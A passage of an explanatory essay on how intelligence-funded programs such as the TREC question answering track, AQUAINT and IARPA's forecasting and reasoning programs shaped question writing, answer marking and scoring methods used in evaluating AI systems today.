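# How intelligence community research programs shaped methods for evaluating AI reasoning

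## The programs, their sponsors and how they were run

From the late 1990s onward, US intelligence agencies helped fund a series of public tests of reasoning. Some tested computer systems that answered questions from large collections of news text. Others tested crowds of people, and later people working with software, on forecasting political events or arguing from incomplete evidence. The main ones were the question answering track of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), the AQUAINT program, and four programs of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) called ACE, HFC, CREATE and REASON. Their organizers had to make the same decisions that people who test AI models face today: who writes the questions, how to score a long answer or a stated probability, whom to compare a system with, and who holds the answer key.

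Today's tests fall roughly into capability evaluations, which measure what an AI system can do, and safety evaluations, which check whether it could cause or enable serious harm or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. The intelligence programs mostly ran capability evaluations, since their sponsors wanted better answers, forecasts and reports. Modern testers of either kind may have inherited, reinvented or dropped the programs' methods, and the history has to be checked separately for each method.

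### Why intelligence agencies paid for open research

The earliest motive was the amount of text to be searched. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran TREC and helped test AQUAINT systems. NIST's *Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence* (2003) describes AQUAINT as addressing a single problem, finding relevant and timely information in massive amounts of data in many languages and genres. AQUAINT's sponsors wanted systems that returned the answer itself, whereas most search systems of the time returned links to documents that an analyst then had to read.

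The sponsors' other motive was to reduce analysts' errors. By the mid-2000s AQUAINT's sponsor, the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), was also funding a program on the causes of those errors. ARDA's *Call for 2005 Challenge Workshop Proposals* names bias, unexamined assumptions and premature attachment to one hypothesis, and describes software "devil's advocates" as a remedy. IARPA's *History* says the agency was founded in 2007, in the aftermath of the attacks of September 11, 2001, with a mandate that included anticipating surprise. To explain the need for REASON, the most recent of the programs, IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023) cites a presidential commission's 2005 finding that nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities came from one source, codenamed "Curveball", who was a fabricator. Agencies had discounted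 or ignored contrary evidence, and policymakers never heard about the fabrications.

These failures explain the later programs better than the earlier ones, because testing had by then shifted from finding text to weighing evidence. ARDA and the TREC question answering track both predate September 2001, and neither began as a project to correct analysts' judgment. ACE also had a more technical motive, since the accuracy of a forecast cannot be computed if the forecast contains no number. Matheny (2010), in *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE)*, told prospective bidders that intelligence forecasts were typically qualitative, and that agencies generally did not quantify disagreement among analysts.

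The research was open partly for organizational reasons. Steven Nixon, the intelligence official who oversaw IARPA's creation, told the magazine of the defense association AFCEA that long-term research inside an agency loses out to current operations every time. AFCEA's *Igniting a Technical Renaissance* reports that he wanted companies, universities and national laboratories to do the work. The forecasting programs also needed hundreds or thousands of participants, far more than an outside team could plausibly have found among people with security clearances. But the public record covers only part of what the agencies did. Ellen Voorhees, who managed TREC at NIST, acknowledged to the journalist Barbara Quint that the intelligence community was undoubtedly doing research of its own that might take a while to appear.

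### From TREC to REASON

NIST has run TREC since 1992. Each year it sets tasks in several areas of text retrieval, called tracks, and research groups test their systems on common material that human judges then mark. Quint reported in *On the TREC Trail* (2004) that well over half the participants came from universities. ARDA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, co-sponsored TREC, and Voorhees said their support was mainly financial. Participants had to publish their results, which Voorhees thought might be one reason Google and Yahoo stayed away.

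The question answering track ran from 1999 to 2007. Its goal, according to Dang's overview of the final year (2007), was to foster systems that return answers rather than documents that contain them. The track began with "factoid" questions, which have a short factual answer, such as the number of calories in a Big Mac. NIST then made the task harder almost every year. Dang's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Question Answering Tasks and Evaluation Methods* (2007) lists the additions: lists and definitions in 2003, series of questions about one target in 2004, questions about relationships in 2005, interaction with the user in 2006, and blogs alongside newswire in 2007.

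ARDA planned AQUAINT, short for Advanced Question Answering for Intelligence, as a six-year research program. The Defense Department and the intelligence community had jointly established ARDA in December 1998 and housed it in the National Security Agency, according to the call for proposals reprinted in SAM Daily's *Acquaint Phase II* (2003). AQUAINT's second phase was to run for two years from the turn of 2004, which puts the start of the first around the end of 2001. ARDA expected to spend $22 million in the second phase on 15 to 20 projects, each receiving $200,000 to $900,000 a year. It wanted systems that could accept a complex question in an analyst's own terms, break it into queries to different sources, and combine the results into one answer. The systems were also to indicate when data were missing or information was probably false.

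The TREC track was already under way when AQUAINT began, and each influenced the other. ARDA said it wanted to go well beyond the kind of question the track had started with, isolated factual questions whose answers sit in one short passage of one document. An AQUAINT analyst would ask several connected questions to meet a larger requirement. That required new ways of marking answers, which were tried out in AQUAINT. Voorhees describes one such pilot in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. Six AQUAINT contractors submitted eight sets of answers to 25 questions such as "What is mold?", and two NIST assessors (people employed to write test questions or mark answers) judged every response independently, partly by checking which facts it contained. The two assessors' marks ranked the systems in nearly the same order, so NIST adopted the method for the much larger TREC track in 2003.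 NIST describes AQUAINT as a sponsor of TREC, which is accurate for these years, but TREC began six years before ARDA.

ARDA was later renamed the Disruptive Technology Office. In 2007 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, merged it with research units from the CIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to form IARPA. IARPA was modeled on DARPA, where its first permanent director, Lisa Porter, had worked as a senior scientist, according to Defense One's *The future of intelligence* (2008). IARPA has no laboratory of its own. Program managers on fixed terms design the programs, and outside teams, which IARPA calls performers, do the research.

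Four of the roughly 90 programs that IARPA has started concern reasoning directly.

The Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) program was meant to find better ways to combine many people's probability judgments about world events. IARPA's *ACE* lists five lead performers. The University of California, Berkeley, led the team known as the Good Judgment Project, which won the tournament and later became a forecasting company. IARPA dates the launch to 2011 and counts millions of forecasts over four years.

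IARPA (2017) announced the Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) in August of that year. Research teams had to build systems that combined human judgments with the output of statistical models. Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* describes a plan for four years of contests, with the pace of questions doubling during that time. But the research finished in May 2020 after nearly three years, according to IARPA's *HFC*.

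CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation) dealt with the arguments behind conclusions. Its research teams built online platforms where groups of people could assess evidence and challenge one another's assumptions. In ODNI's *To Improve Reasoning Through Crowdsourcing* (2017), the program manager Steven Rieber presented it as a follow-up to ACE that would test whether crowds, having shown they could forecast, could also reason through complex questions. George Mason University (2017) put its own contract at $7.4 million, a substantial sum for this kind of research and about a third of what ARDA had set aside for a whole phase of AQUAINT. IARPA's *Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation (CREATE)* gives a planned length of four and a half years, but IARPA closed the program in February 2020, about three years after announcing it. HFC also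 ended early, so both programs produced less evidence than their designers intended.

REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online) is a program to build software that comments on an analyst's draft. Rieber, a former philosophy professor who had worked on analytic standards at ODNI, again managed the program. He had noticed that structured methods of analysis took more time than busy analysts had. IARPA's *REASON* compares the intended tool to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. The tool is meant to find relevant evidence that the analyst has missed, including contrary evidence, and identify strengths and weaknesses in the argument. The analyst decides what to do with the comments. IARPA issued the call for proposals in March 2023. Before the launch, Rieber told DefenseScoop that machines able to write good analytic reports on their own were "still a long way off" (*IARPA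 to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips to improve intel reports*).

| Program | Planned length | Lead performers | Testers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 4 years, renewable yearly | Applied Research Associates; Draper Laboratory; George Mason University; Jacobs Strategic Solutions Group; University of California, Berkeley | A government test team | IARPA |
| HFC | 4 years | HRL Laboratories; Raytheon BBN; University of Southern California | MITRE, with Good Judgment Inc. and Cultivate Labs | Intelligence Community News |
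| CREATE | 54 months, in phases of 23, 17 and 14 | George Mason University; Syracuse University; Monash University; University of Melbourne | Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, with Good Judgment Inc. | ODNI |
| REASON | 42 months, in phases of 24 and 18 | Several teams expected at launch | An independent test team | DefenseScoop |

### The common form of a program

In an IARPA program, research teams compete under contract. The clearest example is IARPA's 2010 call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program*, which set the rules before anyone had made a forecast.

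ACE began with numerical targets for improvement over a control group, which the government would recruit and test on the same questions at the same time as the performers. (In other programs the control could be a simple method instead of people.) The control forecast was the plain average of the group's probabilities, and each performer had to beat it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second, 50% in the third and more than 50% in the fourth. The measure was average squared error, so lower was better: if the control forecast scored 0.30, a performer needed 0.24 to pass the first year and 0.15 to pass the third. The targets were partly guesswork. In the draft that Matheny had shown to bidders a month earlier, the program lasted five years and the fourth-year target was 65%. IARPA dropped that figure, but by the program's own account the winning team went on to exceed it.

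Every research team received the same questions, about 100 a year, and had to recruit its own forecasters. IARPA wanted separate groups so that it could distinguish how well each team's method performed. A team could elicit, weight and combine judgments however it liked, but it could not pay forecasters for accuracy.

Continued funding depended on the scores. A contract covered one base year, and IARPA could then renew it for up to three more years, one at a time. The teams' evaluation reports were due in month 11, and IARPA decided on renewal in month 12. Teams offering only minor improvements on existing methods would not continue.

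A government test team evaluated the performers' work and had continuous access to their forecasts. An independent test team is separate from the performers and writes the tests, holds the answers and scores the results. Performers could nominate questions, but the program manager chose which ones to assign, and performers received results only after the questions had expired. By the end of the second year, users had to average at least 85% on a test of interpreting the systems' output. IARPA planned to test the finished software with serving intelligence analysts in the fourth year.

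Conflict-of-interest rules supported the separation. A company that advised IARPA could not also compete for an ACE contract without a waiver from the director. In REASON, IARPA barred the Energy Department's national laboratories from performer teams because their special relationship with the government gives them access to privileged information. REASON's performers also had to make their software work with an interface that IARPA supplied (SAM Daily, 2023) so that the testers could run it themselves.

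According to a federal case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, numerical targets are a hallmark of every IARPA program. Other features of program design varied more. Rieber said that REASON's performers would not compete against one another, because IARPA wanted to fund several different approaches. The earlier efforts were even less structured. In its call for the second phase of AQUAINT, ARDA asked for "significant increases in capability" but set no percentage, and many of the contractors worked on separate pieces of the problem, so they could not be ranked by a single score. Like the later programs, TREC and AQUAINT had an outside grader, NIST, and gave the same questions to everyone who entered a given test.

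### Three grades of evidence for inheritance

A modern AI test can closely resemble one of these programs without having been influenced by it, so claims of influence need to be graded by the evidence for them.

The best evidence is a *documented link*, where the later test cites the earlier one. For example, when definition questions moved from AQUAINT to TREC, Voorhees described the transfer in print. A citation shows that the later designers knew the earlier work, but finding out how much they took from it requires comparing the two designs.

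Two tests have a *shared route* when the same people or the same money connect them. Rieber managed both CREATE and REASON, which is enough to give them a shared route. This is limited evidence that methods carried over from one to the other, since people don't always bring their methods along when they change jobs, and a sponsor can pay for two projects that have little to do with each other.

When two tests only look alike, the evidence is a *resemblance*. This is the weakest kind of evidence because many of the programs' tools came from elsewhere. ACE scored its forecasts with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast, which was developed to evaluate weather forecasts. A developer who scores a language model's predictions this way today may have learned the method from ACE, meteorology or a statistics course. Control groups are even older and more widely used. A resemblance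 is more persuasive when the shared feature is odd or specific enough that two groups would be unlikely to arrive at it separately.

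## Writing the questions

Test builders can invent questions, collect them from people who wanted an answer, or ask professionals to write tasks from their own work. Inventing questions gives them the most control, since they can check that each one is clear and has an answer. But the writer often already knows the answer, and the wording tends to give it away. Real users' questions mostly avoid this problem, though many are vague and some have no answer in the documents a system may search. Professionals can explain why they want to know something, but their time is expensive, so they write few questions. The intelligence programs used all three sources at one time or another.

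### Invented questions and search logs

The question answering track began in 1999 at TREC-8, where NIST used questions constructed for the track. *The TREC Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2001) reports that the best systems answered about 70% of them correctly. NIST's review of its own method, *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Evaluation* (Voorhees and Tice, 2000), found no serious flaws but concluded that the task should more closely match something a user would do.

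A year later, TREC-9 used real users' questions. According to NIST's *TREC-9 QA Data*, some came from a log of questions people had asked Microsoft's Encarta encyclopedia, and the rest were derived from the query log of the search engine Excite. The top score fell to about 65%, but Voorhees still considered this a very significant improvement in the technology because users' questions had made the test considerably harder.

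The fall was probably much larger than five points for most participants. Only one system, Falcon from Southern Methodist University, reached 65%, whereas the TREC-8 figure of 70% described more than one system. The next best system in TREC-9 answered about 42% of the questions (Voorhees, 2001, *Overview of the TREC-9 Question Answering Track*).

Besides the new source of questions, NIST's *Changes from TREC-8 Track* lists a larger document collection and a new requirement that the document a system returned had to support its answer. A larger collection contains more wrong passages, and the new requirement removed credit for lucky guesses. Some of the 693 questions were also rewordings by NIST's assessors rather than users' own words. To measure how much the users' questions lowered scores, NIST would have had to give the same systems both kinds of question over the same documents. Voorhees's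 explanation is still plausible. People typing questions into an encyclopedia had not seen the news stories, whereas someone who writes a question while looking at a story tends to reuse its words, which helps a system that works by matching words.

NIST kept using logs for several years. The main questions in 2001 came from MSNSearch and AskJeeves, according to NIST's *TREC 2001 QA Data* (2002). The factoid and definition questions in 2003 came from Microsoft and AOL, according to NIST's *TREC 2003 QA Data*. The assessors wrote the list questions in both years.

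In 2004 the track changed to series of questions about one target, such as a person or a company, and the assessors took over writing the questions. A log of separate queries would have been a poor source for such series. The assessors wrote most of the 2004 series before searching the document collection, which kept the answers from influencing the wording. But many series were unusable because the collection had too little information to answer them.

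The next year, NIST reversed the order and had assessors search before they wrote their questions. According to Voorhees and Dang's *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, assessors tried to phrase each question as they would have if they had not seen the documents. They left out a fact if a question about it would too obviously have been written from the answer. Each series also had to include a list question whose answers were names, so assessors sometimes asked for lists that did not interest them. Voorhees and Dang acknowledge that the series may not be true samples of what the assessors wanted to know. After four years of borrowing users' questions, the track was again using questions written for a test, though more carefully than in 1999.

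Participants could also find many answers by looking up the target in Wikipedia, a problem that is familiar today. In 2005, NIST added events to the possible targets because an event, such as the sinking of the submarine Kursk, was less likely to have a page with all the answers.

The difficulty kept changing even when the format stayed the same. Language Computer Corporation had the best factoid score in both 2005 and 2006, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 58%. Dang, Lin and Kelly's *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track* attributes the general decline to harder questions and stricter assessors. The rule for questions in the present tense also changed. Before 2006, "Ronald Reagan" was a correct answer to a question about who is president if the system cited a document from 1987. From 2006, the answer had to be the most recent one in the collection. Because of these changes,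 a lower score from one year to the next is weak evidence that the systems were getting worse.

### Questions from analysts

NIST's assessors wrote the main series' questions for an imaginary adult who reads US newspapers. AQUAINT's sponsors had a different user in mind, and the program's pilots added that user's questions to the tests. NIST's *Additional QA Resources* lists three of these pilots, on definitions, relationships and opinions.

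For the 2005 opinion pilot, four analysts wrote 50 questions on 20 topics. One question was whether other countries supported Guatemala's claim on Belize. For that question, a system had to return the evidence an analyst would use to write an answer, but did not have to write the answer itself. NIST did not tell participants which questions were about opinions and which about facts. The TREC track's successor in 2008 also used opinion questions, arranged in short series, according to NIST's *TAC 2008 Question Answering Track*.

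The relationship pilot had more influence on TREC. AQUAINT's analysts defined a relationship as one entity having both the means and a reason to influence another. They identified eight kinds, including money, family ties, the movement of goods and being in the same place. They were also concerned about missing evidence, which usually isn't a worry for a newspaper reader asking where the Iditarod race starts. If a system finds no sign of a suspected tie, the tie may not exist, someone may be hiding it, or the system may have missed it.

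TREC repeated the pilot as a task in 2005. Four military analysts wrote 25 topics, each with a few sentences of context followed by a question or a request for evidence. In 2006 the organizers turned this into the complex, interactive question answering task, known as ciQA. Every ciQA topic had a template, which was a question in a fixed form with blanks to fill in, and a narrative, which was free text about what the analyst wanted. The five templates covered the transport of goods, ties between two entities, the effect of one thing on another, someone's position on an issue, and involvement in an event. The task ran again in 2007 with the same templates.

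TREC also reissued the 2005 topics in the new format for participants to practice on. The template for one of them reads: "What evidence is there for transport of [arms] from [any country] to [Colombian insurgents]?" If a system had only the template, almost any report of weapons reaching the insurgents would answer the question, including one about the size of a captured shipment. The narrative narrows the request. The analyst is concerned about arms trafficking to the insurgents and wants to know the routes and who is involved.

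The answer key that Voorhees and Dang published for this topic fits the narrative closely. It consists of six nuggets, facts for which an assessor can decide yes or no whether an answer contains them. Assessors marked three of the six as vital to a good answer:

- Planes carried weapons from Jordan to Peru and dropped them over southern Colombia.
- Jordan said a Peruvian general had bought the rifles and arranged to ship them along the Amazon.
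- The FARC, an insurgent group, received arms through Ecuador and from the Pacific and Atlantic coasts.

Each of these describes a route and names a country or person involved. The other three were acceptable but not necessary: Jordan's denial that it was smuggling, Peru's claim that no such general existed, and the general point that arms crossed several borders.

The narrative was also important because the five assessors who marked the answers had not written the topics and needed it to understand what the analysts wanted. It may not have been enough. Peru's claim bears directly on whether the story about the general is true, and an analyst worried about deception might well have called it vital.

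In the ciQA topics, the narrative sometimes changes the question. In one topic from 2006, the template is a request for evidence that drugs move from Mexico to the United States. In the narrative, the analyst already assumes that they do, and wants to know what the authorities are doing to reduce the traffic and whether they are succeeding. A system that answered only the template could return a long list of drug shipments without helping this analyst.

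But the systems of 2006 seem to have gained little from the narratives. As a baseline, the University of Maryland built a simple program that searched with the template alone and returned sentences sharing at least one significant word with it. Dang and colleagues found that only two of the participants' initial submissions scored higher, and one of those had human help. This may be partly because the scoring rewarded coverage much more than brevity. Only six groups took part, so the result is better evidence about those systems than about narratives in general.

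Military analysts had written the 2005 topics, but with the move to templates in 2006, NIST's assessors wrote the 30 topics, six for each template. Their narratives still begin with phrases such as "The analyst would like to know", although the analyst was now fictional. Templates made the topics easier to produce and compare, and let system builders know which question types to prepare for, but the test could no longer include a need that fitted none of the five templates. Even the narratives by real analysts gave only part of the purpose. They described what the analyst wanted to know, but usually not who would read the report or what decision depended on it. A 2006 workshop on report writing provided more of this context, with scenarios that gave each analyst a customer and a role.

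### Questions about the future

Questions for the ACE forecasting tournament had to be clear before anyone knew the answer, whereas a TREC assessor could settle a doubtful case by rereading the documents. If forecasters interpret a question differently, their probabilities refer to different events and can't be compared with a single score. So a forecasting question needs a deadline and a rule for deciding the outcome that any two readers would apply the same way.

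A question should also have an uncertain answer. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that ACE's questions mostly concerned geopolitical events between a month and a year away, chosen so that a reasonable forecast would fall between 10% and 90%. Kokotajlo got that range from a conversation with a superforecaster, one of the top 2% of forecasters in the winning team, so it is better treated as a rule of thumb than as IARPA's official specification.

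The scoring rule is the reason for such a range. Under the squared-error score, a forecaster who says *f* when an event's true probability is *p* has an expected penalty (*f* − *p*)² higher than that of a forecaster who knows *p*. If the true probability is 2% and everyone's forecast lies between 0% and 10%, the worst forecaster's extra penalty is at most 0.0064. If the true probability is 50%, someone who says 80% has an extra penalty of 0.09, about fourteen times as much. With around 100 questions a year, ACE had to limit the number on which good and bad forecasters would score almost the same.

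Suppose an official asks whether the South China Sea is becoming more dangerous. Two people could follow the news for a year, agree on every fact, and still disagree about the answer. The question writer first has to choose an event that would count as danger, such as a death, and then a period. The result might be something like the example Kokotajlo gives from the tournament: whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.

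This is much better, but in that short form it still leaves room for argument. A patrol ship might ram a fishing boat and claim it was an accident. A sailor might be hurt in December and die in January. Governments might disagree about whether anyone died at all. A version that deals with these cases could read:

> Will at least one person die between January 1 and December 31, 2013, because one country's vessel or aircraft deliberately used force against another country's vessel or aircraft in the South China Sea? Ramming counts as force. The answer is yes only if two of three named news agencies report by January 15, 2014, that the act was deliberate and caused the death.

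The writer would then check the question against recent history. If such deaths had occurred in each of the past ten years, or in none of the past fifty, the answer would probably be too obvious, and the writer would have to raise or lower the threshold.

The official did not ask about deaths, so the precise question can miss what they wanted to know. A year of near-collisions and live-fire warnings could make the sea far more dangerous, and the answer could still be "no". Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, warned forecasters not to answer a broader question than the one on the page. His example was a question about whether tests would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's body, which forecasters might confuse with whether Israel would have been willing to assassinate him. Keeping the two questions separate helps a forecaster's score, but an intelligence agency may care more about the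 broader one. Tetlock proposed asking clusters of precise questions that each provide some evidence about the broader question. As of 2019, according to Kokotajlo, he had not yet tested how well this works.

The 10% to 90% range excludes events that nearly everyone considers impossible, even though IARPA's mandate included anticipating surprise. Whether a question falls within the range also depends on who is judging. Superforecasters were on the correct side of 50% almost all the time, and Kokotajlo suspects that most of their forecasts were more than 90% confident and nearly always right. Either many questions were less uncertain than their writers thought, or they became less uncertain as the deadline approached.

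### Where current tests get their questions

The closest institutional descendant of these tests is TREC's track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model searches a document collection and writes an answer with citations. In 2025 its organizers replaced short queries with narratives of two or three sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) says that such narratives were not readily available and were cumbersome for people to write, so the organizers generated 105 of them automatically from clusters of related queries.

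For instance, one cluster included a query about whether professional athletes are overpaid and another about how professional sports influence culture. The resulting narrative expresses an interest in the social impact of sports, including pay, inclusion, culture and business, and in how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and the popularity of different sports. Language models then divided each narrative into at most ten smaller topics and labeled each topic "vital" or "okay", the same labels NIST's assessors had used for nuggets. People reviewed the lists and corrected any errors.

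These narratives do nearly the opposite of those from 2006. The Colombian narrative narrowed a broad question to what one analyst needed, whereas the sports narrative joins several narrow questions into a broad one. The sports narrative has a first-person speaker but no customer, and it's hard to imagine what the speaker would do with the answer. It tests whether a system can cover many aspects of a subject, but it is a weaker test of whether the system can tell which aspects matter to a particular reader.

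The two tasks are connected through TREC, where both ran, and through Jimmy Lin, who helped write both overviews. The format is older than ciQA, since Voorhees and Dang had already described the military analysts' topics as "TREC-like". AQUAINT had added an analyst with a reason for asking, but the 2025 track did not include one.

Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in 2025, relies on experts instead. Specialists in many academic subjects wrote its roughly 2,500 questions, most of which have a short answer that a program can check. The organizers wanted questions that a quick web search would not answer, much as NIST had wanted targets that Wikipedia did not cover. They also tried each proposed question on leading language models and rejected those that the models answered correctly, so the low scores at launch partly reflect this selection. ACE's rule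 defined difficulty by what informed people were unsure about, which does not change when a better model comes out. The exam's questions also don't include a customer or purpose. Its only connection with the intelligence programs is a faint resemblance, because universities have long asked specialists to write difficult exams.

OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, has more in common with the topics the military analysts wrote. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations based its tasks on their own work. A task usually comes with the files a person in that job would have and requires a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a set of slides. Many tasks also assign the model a job and explain who needs the result, so GDPval often includes the customer that the ciQA narratives left out. This resemblance, too, does not establish influence, because employers and licensing boards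 were testing people with samples of real work long before AQUAINT, and OpenAI could easily have arrived at the design from there.

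## Marking short answers

TREC treated marking a short answer, such as "Nicole Kidman", as a matter of judgment. NIST's assessors read the responses, and NIST measured how much the results depended on which assessor read them. NIST's *TREC-9 Track Evaluation* reports an average of 309 responses per question, or more than 200,000 for the whole test, with one assessor reading all the responses to a given question. Many current benchmarks instead use software that compares each response with one stored answer.

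### Four verdicts

In the track's first three years, a response could be a snippet of text that contained the answer, so a system could get full credit without picking out the answer itself. For the 2001 question "What river in the US is known as the Big Muddy?", the assessors accepted "the Mississippi", but they also accepted "Known as Big Muddy, the Mississippi is the longest" and a string of fragments that began with Mud Island and ended with Memphis.

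From 2002, a response had to consist of the answer and nothing else, together with a document from the collection that supported it. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, defines the four verdicts an assessor could give. For the river question, they would work like this:

| Verdict | Response | Document returned with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "the Ohio" | Any |
| Not supported | "the Mississippi" | A report on floods that never mentions the nickname |
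| Not exact | "Known as Big Muddy, the Mississippi is the longest" | A story that gives the nickname |
| Right | "the Mississippi" | A story that gives the nickname |

Only responses judged "right" earned credit. NIST's guidelines were somewhat flexible about exactness and accepted "Mississippi river", although the word "river" adds nothing. But a correct answer accompanied by a justification was not exact, even if the justification was good.

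The true answer in the second row of the table was marked down because TREC was testing whether systems could find information in a collection, and a reader who opened the flood report would have no way to check the answer. *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) gives a less obvious case. Asked for the first black heavyweight champion, a system correctly returns "Jack Johnson". Its document says that Joe Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson whom the boxing world allowed near the title, which doesn't establish that nobody came before Johnson.

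The rule mattered most for systems that found an answer on the web and then looked in the collection for a document to support it. One such system, which Lin had helped build, found no supporting document for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. Counting those answers as correct would have raised its score by a third.

In TREC-9, assessors accepted an answer if its document supported it, even if the document was wrong. This spared them from fact-checking the news, but TREC's scores therefore measure agreement with a collection of documents rather than factual accuracy.

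### Mean reciprocal rank

From 1999 to 2001, a system could return up to five answers to each question, with its best guess first. Its score for the question was 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer, or zero if none was correct. The average over all questions is called the mean reciprocal rank.

Suppose a system answers three questions. Its first guess is correct on question one, its fourth guess is the first correct one on question two, and none of its guesses is correct on question three. Its score is (1 + 1/4 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42.

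The measure gives partial credit when the correct answer is not ranked first, and the credit falls fastest near the top of the list. Moving a correct answer from first place to second lowers the question's score by 0.5, while moving it from fourth to fifth lowers it by only 0.05. A system whose second guess was correct on all three questions would score 0.50, higher than the one above, although its first guess was never right. In 2002, NIST allowed only one answer per question and had systems rank their answers by confidence, so it also changed the score.

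### Assessors disagree, but rankings hold

In the first year of the track, NIST had three assessors mark every question independently. Voorhees and Tice (2000) found that the assessors legitimately disagreed even about short factual answers. Most disagreements concerned how complete an answer had to be, such as whether a surname was enough or how precise a date or place should be. NIST accepted these differences because the eventual users of such systems would disagree in the same ways.

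NIST needed to know whether the disagreement changed the results. It scored every system with one assessor's marks at a time and compared the resulting rankings with the official one, which combined all three sets of marks. It measured the similarity with Kendall's tau, a statistic that is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.956, which means only about 2% of the pairs of systems changed order.

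Voorhees repeated the experiment in 2002 because the new rules could have made the marks less reliable. The three assessors disagreed on 1,886 of 15,948 responses, or 12%. The rate was this low because most responses were plainly wrong and easy to agree on. The assessors disagreed on half of the 3,725 responses that at least one of them did not mark wrong. A third of all the disagreements were between "right" and "not exact". For example, the answer to "Who is Tom Cruise married to?" was Nicole Kidman, according to the collection's news stories, which dated from 1996 to 2000. Some assessors accepted "Kidman" or "actress Nicole Kidman", and others did not.

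Voorhees also found that a system's credit depended on the choice of assessor in 1,349 of the 1,886 cases, where at least one assessor marked the response right and at least one did not. Yet the average tau was 0.930 for the official score and 0.945 for the number of correct answers, both above the 0.9 that NIST considered acceptable.

The rankings hardly changed because a strict assessor who rejects "Kidman" rejects it from every system that returns it, which lowers all their scores. That makes the comparison between two systems trustworthy, but not the scores themselves. A system with 60% correct might have had 55% or 65% with a different assessor, and neither would be the true figure. The argument also assumes that strictness affects all systems about equally. That was reasonable in 2002, when every system had to return a short string from a news story, but it is less safe when some systems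 answer in a word and others in a paragraph.

### How large a difference has to be

Even with perfect marking, one system can outscore another because the questions happened to suit it. To estimate how often this happens, Voorhees repeatedly drew two random sets of equal size, with no questions in common, from the 500 questions used in 2002. She compared each pair of systems on both sets and counted how often the two sets favored different systems. Each set could contain at most 250 questions, so she fitted curves to the results and extended them to estimate the rate for sets of 500.

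If two systems' scores differed by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lower-scoring system would win about 8 in 100 new tests of 500 questions. The difference had to reach 0.07 before that rate fell below 5%. By that standard, the systems in third to fifth place were tied, and so were those in sixth to tenth. Differences between assessors supported the same threshold. Between single assessors' rankings and the official one, 177 pairs of systems changed order, and all of them differed by less than 0.07.

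The threshold applies to the score TREC used that year, which gave extra weight to the answers a system was most confident about. A single disputed verdict near the top of the list could move that score considerably, so the threshold may be smaller for a plain percentage of correct answers. The method works with any score, and anyone could repeat it on any benchmark with published results for each question.

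### Marking without assessors

TREC's assessors marked participating systems once a year. For researchers who wanted to test a system at other times, NIST released a scoring program, patterns that matched the accepted answers, and lists of documents known to support those answers. Voorhees warned that these materials could not accurately score a system whose answers the assessors had not read, but researchers published comparisons based on them anyway.

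Lin showed that automatic scores could be far too low. A person found answers by hand to the first 100 questions of 2002, which should have scored close to 100%, but the automatic score was 53%. The lists contained about four supporting documents per question, mostly ones that the participants' systems had found, and the program rejected a correct answer if it came from any other document. In another test, Lin removed the documents that only the best team of 2003 had contributed and scored its system again. The system's score fell from 65% to 45%, and its rank fell from first to seventh. Checking only the answer was too lenient, since it gave credit for answers like the one about Jack Johnson.

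Later benchmarks mostly dropped the document and kept the automatic marking, often in a stricter form that required the response to match a stored answer word for word. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) had people mark the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from a popular benchmark. One system was InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that tended to answer in full sentences. It scored 12.6% under exact matching and 71.4% when people marked its answers. When it was given 64 sample questions with short answers beforehand, its exact-match score rose by 21 points but its score from people rose by only 4, so most of the exact-match gain came from a change in style.

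Here the rankings changed with the marking method. InstructGPT with the sample questions ranked eleventh of the 12 systems by exact matching and first by human marking. It led the next system by only about eight questions, so its first place is uncertain, but a rise of ten places is hard to attribute to chance. The tau between the exact-matching and human rankings was 0.23, far below any recorded at TREC between two assessors.

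*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports more mixed results. When human marking replaced word matching, all five systems changed rank on one set of questions, but none did on another. So word matching can rank systems correctly, but benchmark designers can't assume it will.

Kamalloo and colleagues also obtained the original TREC submissions from 2002 and tested newer systems on 444 of that year's questions, which makes their study a documented link to TREC. Marking with NIST-style answer patterns ranked the newer systems almost as human marking did, but its scores were about 10 points too low on average. Only human marking put InstructGPT ahead of the best system of 2002, by about three points. The comparison favors InstructGPT, however, because it answered from memory and returned no document, so all its correct answers would have been unsupported under TREC's rules.

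### Answer keys and margins of error today

The answer key can also be wrong. In Kamalloo and colleagues' main test, about 14% of the correct answers that exact matching missed involved a faulty key or an ambiguous question. One key gave the largest ethnic group in Mexico as K'iche' instead of Mestizos.

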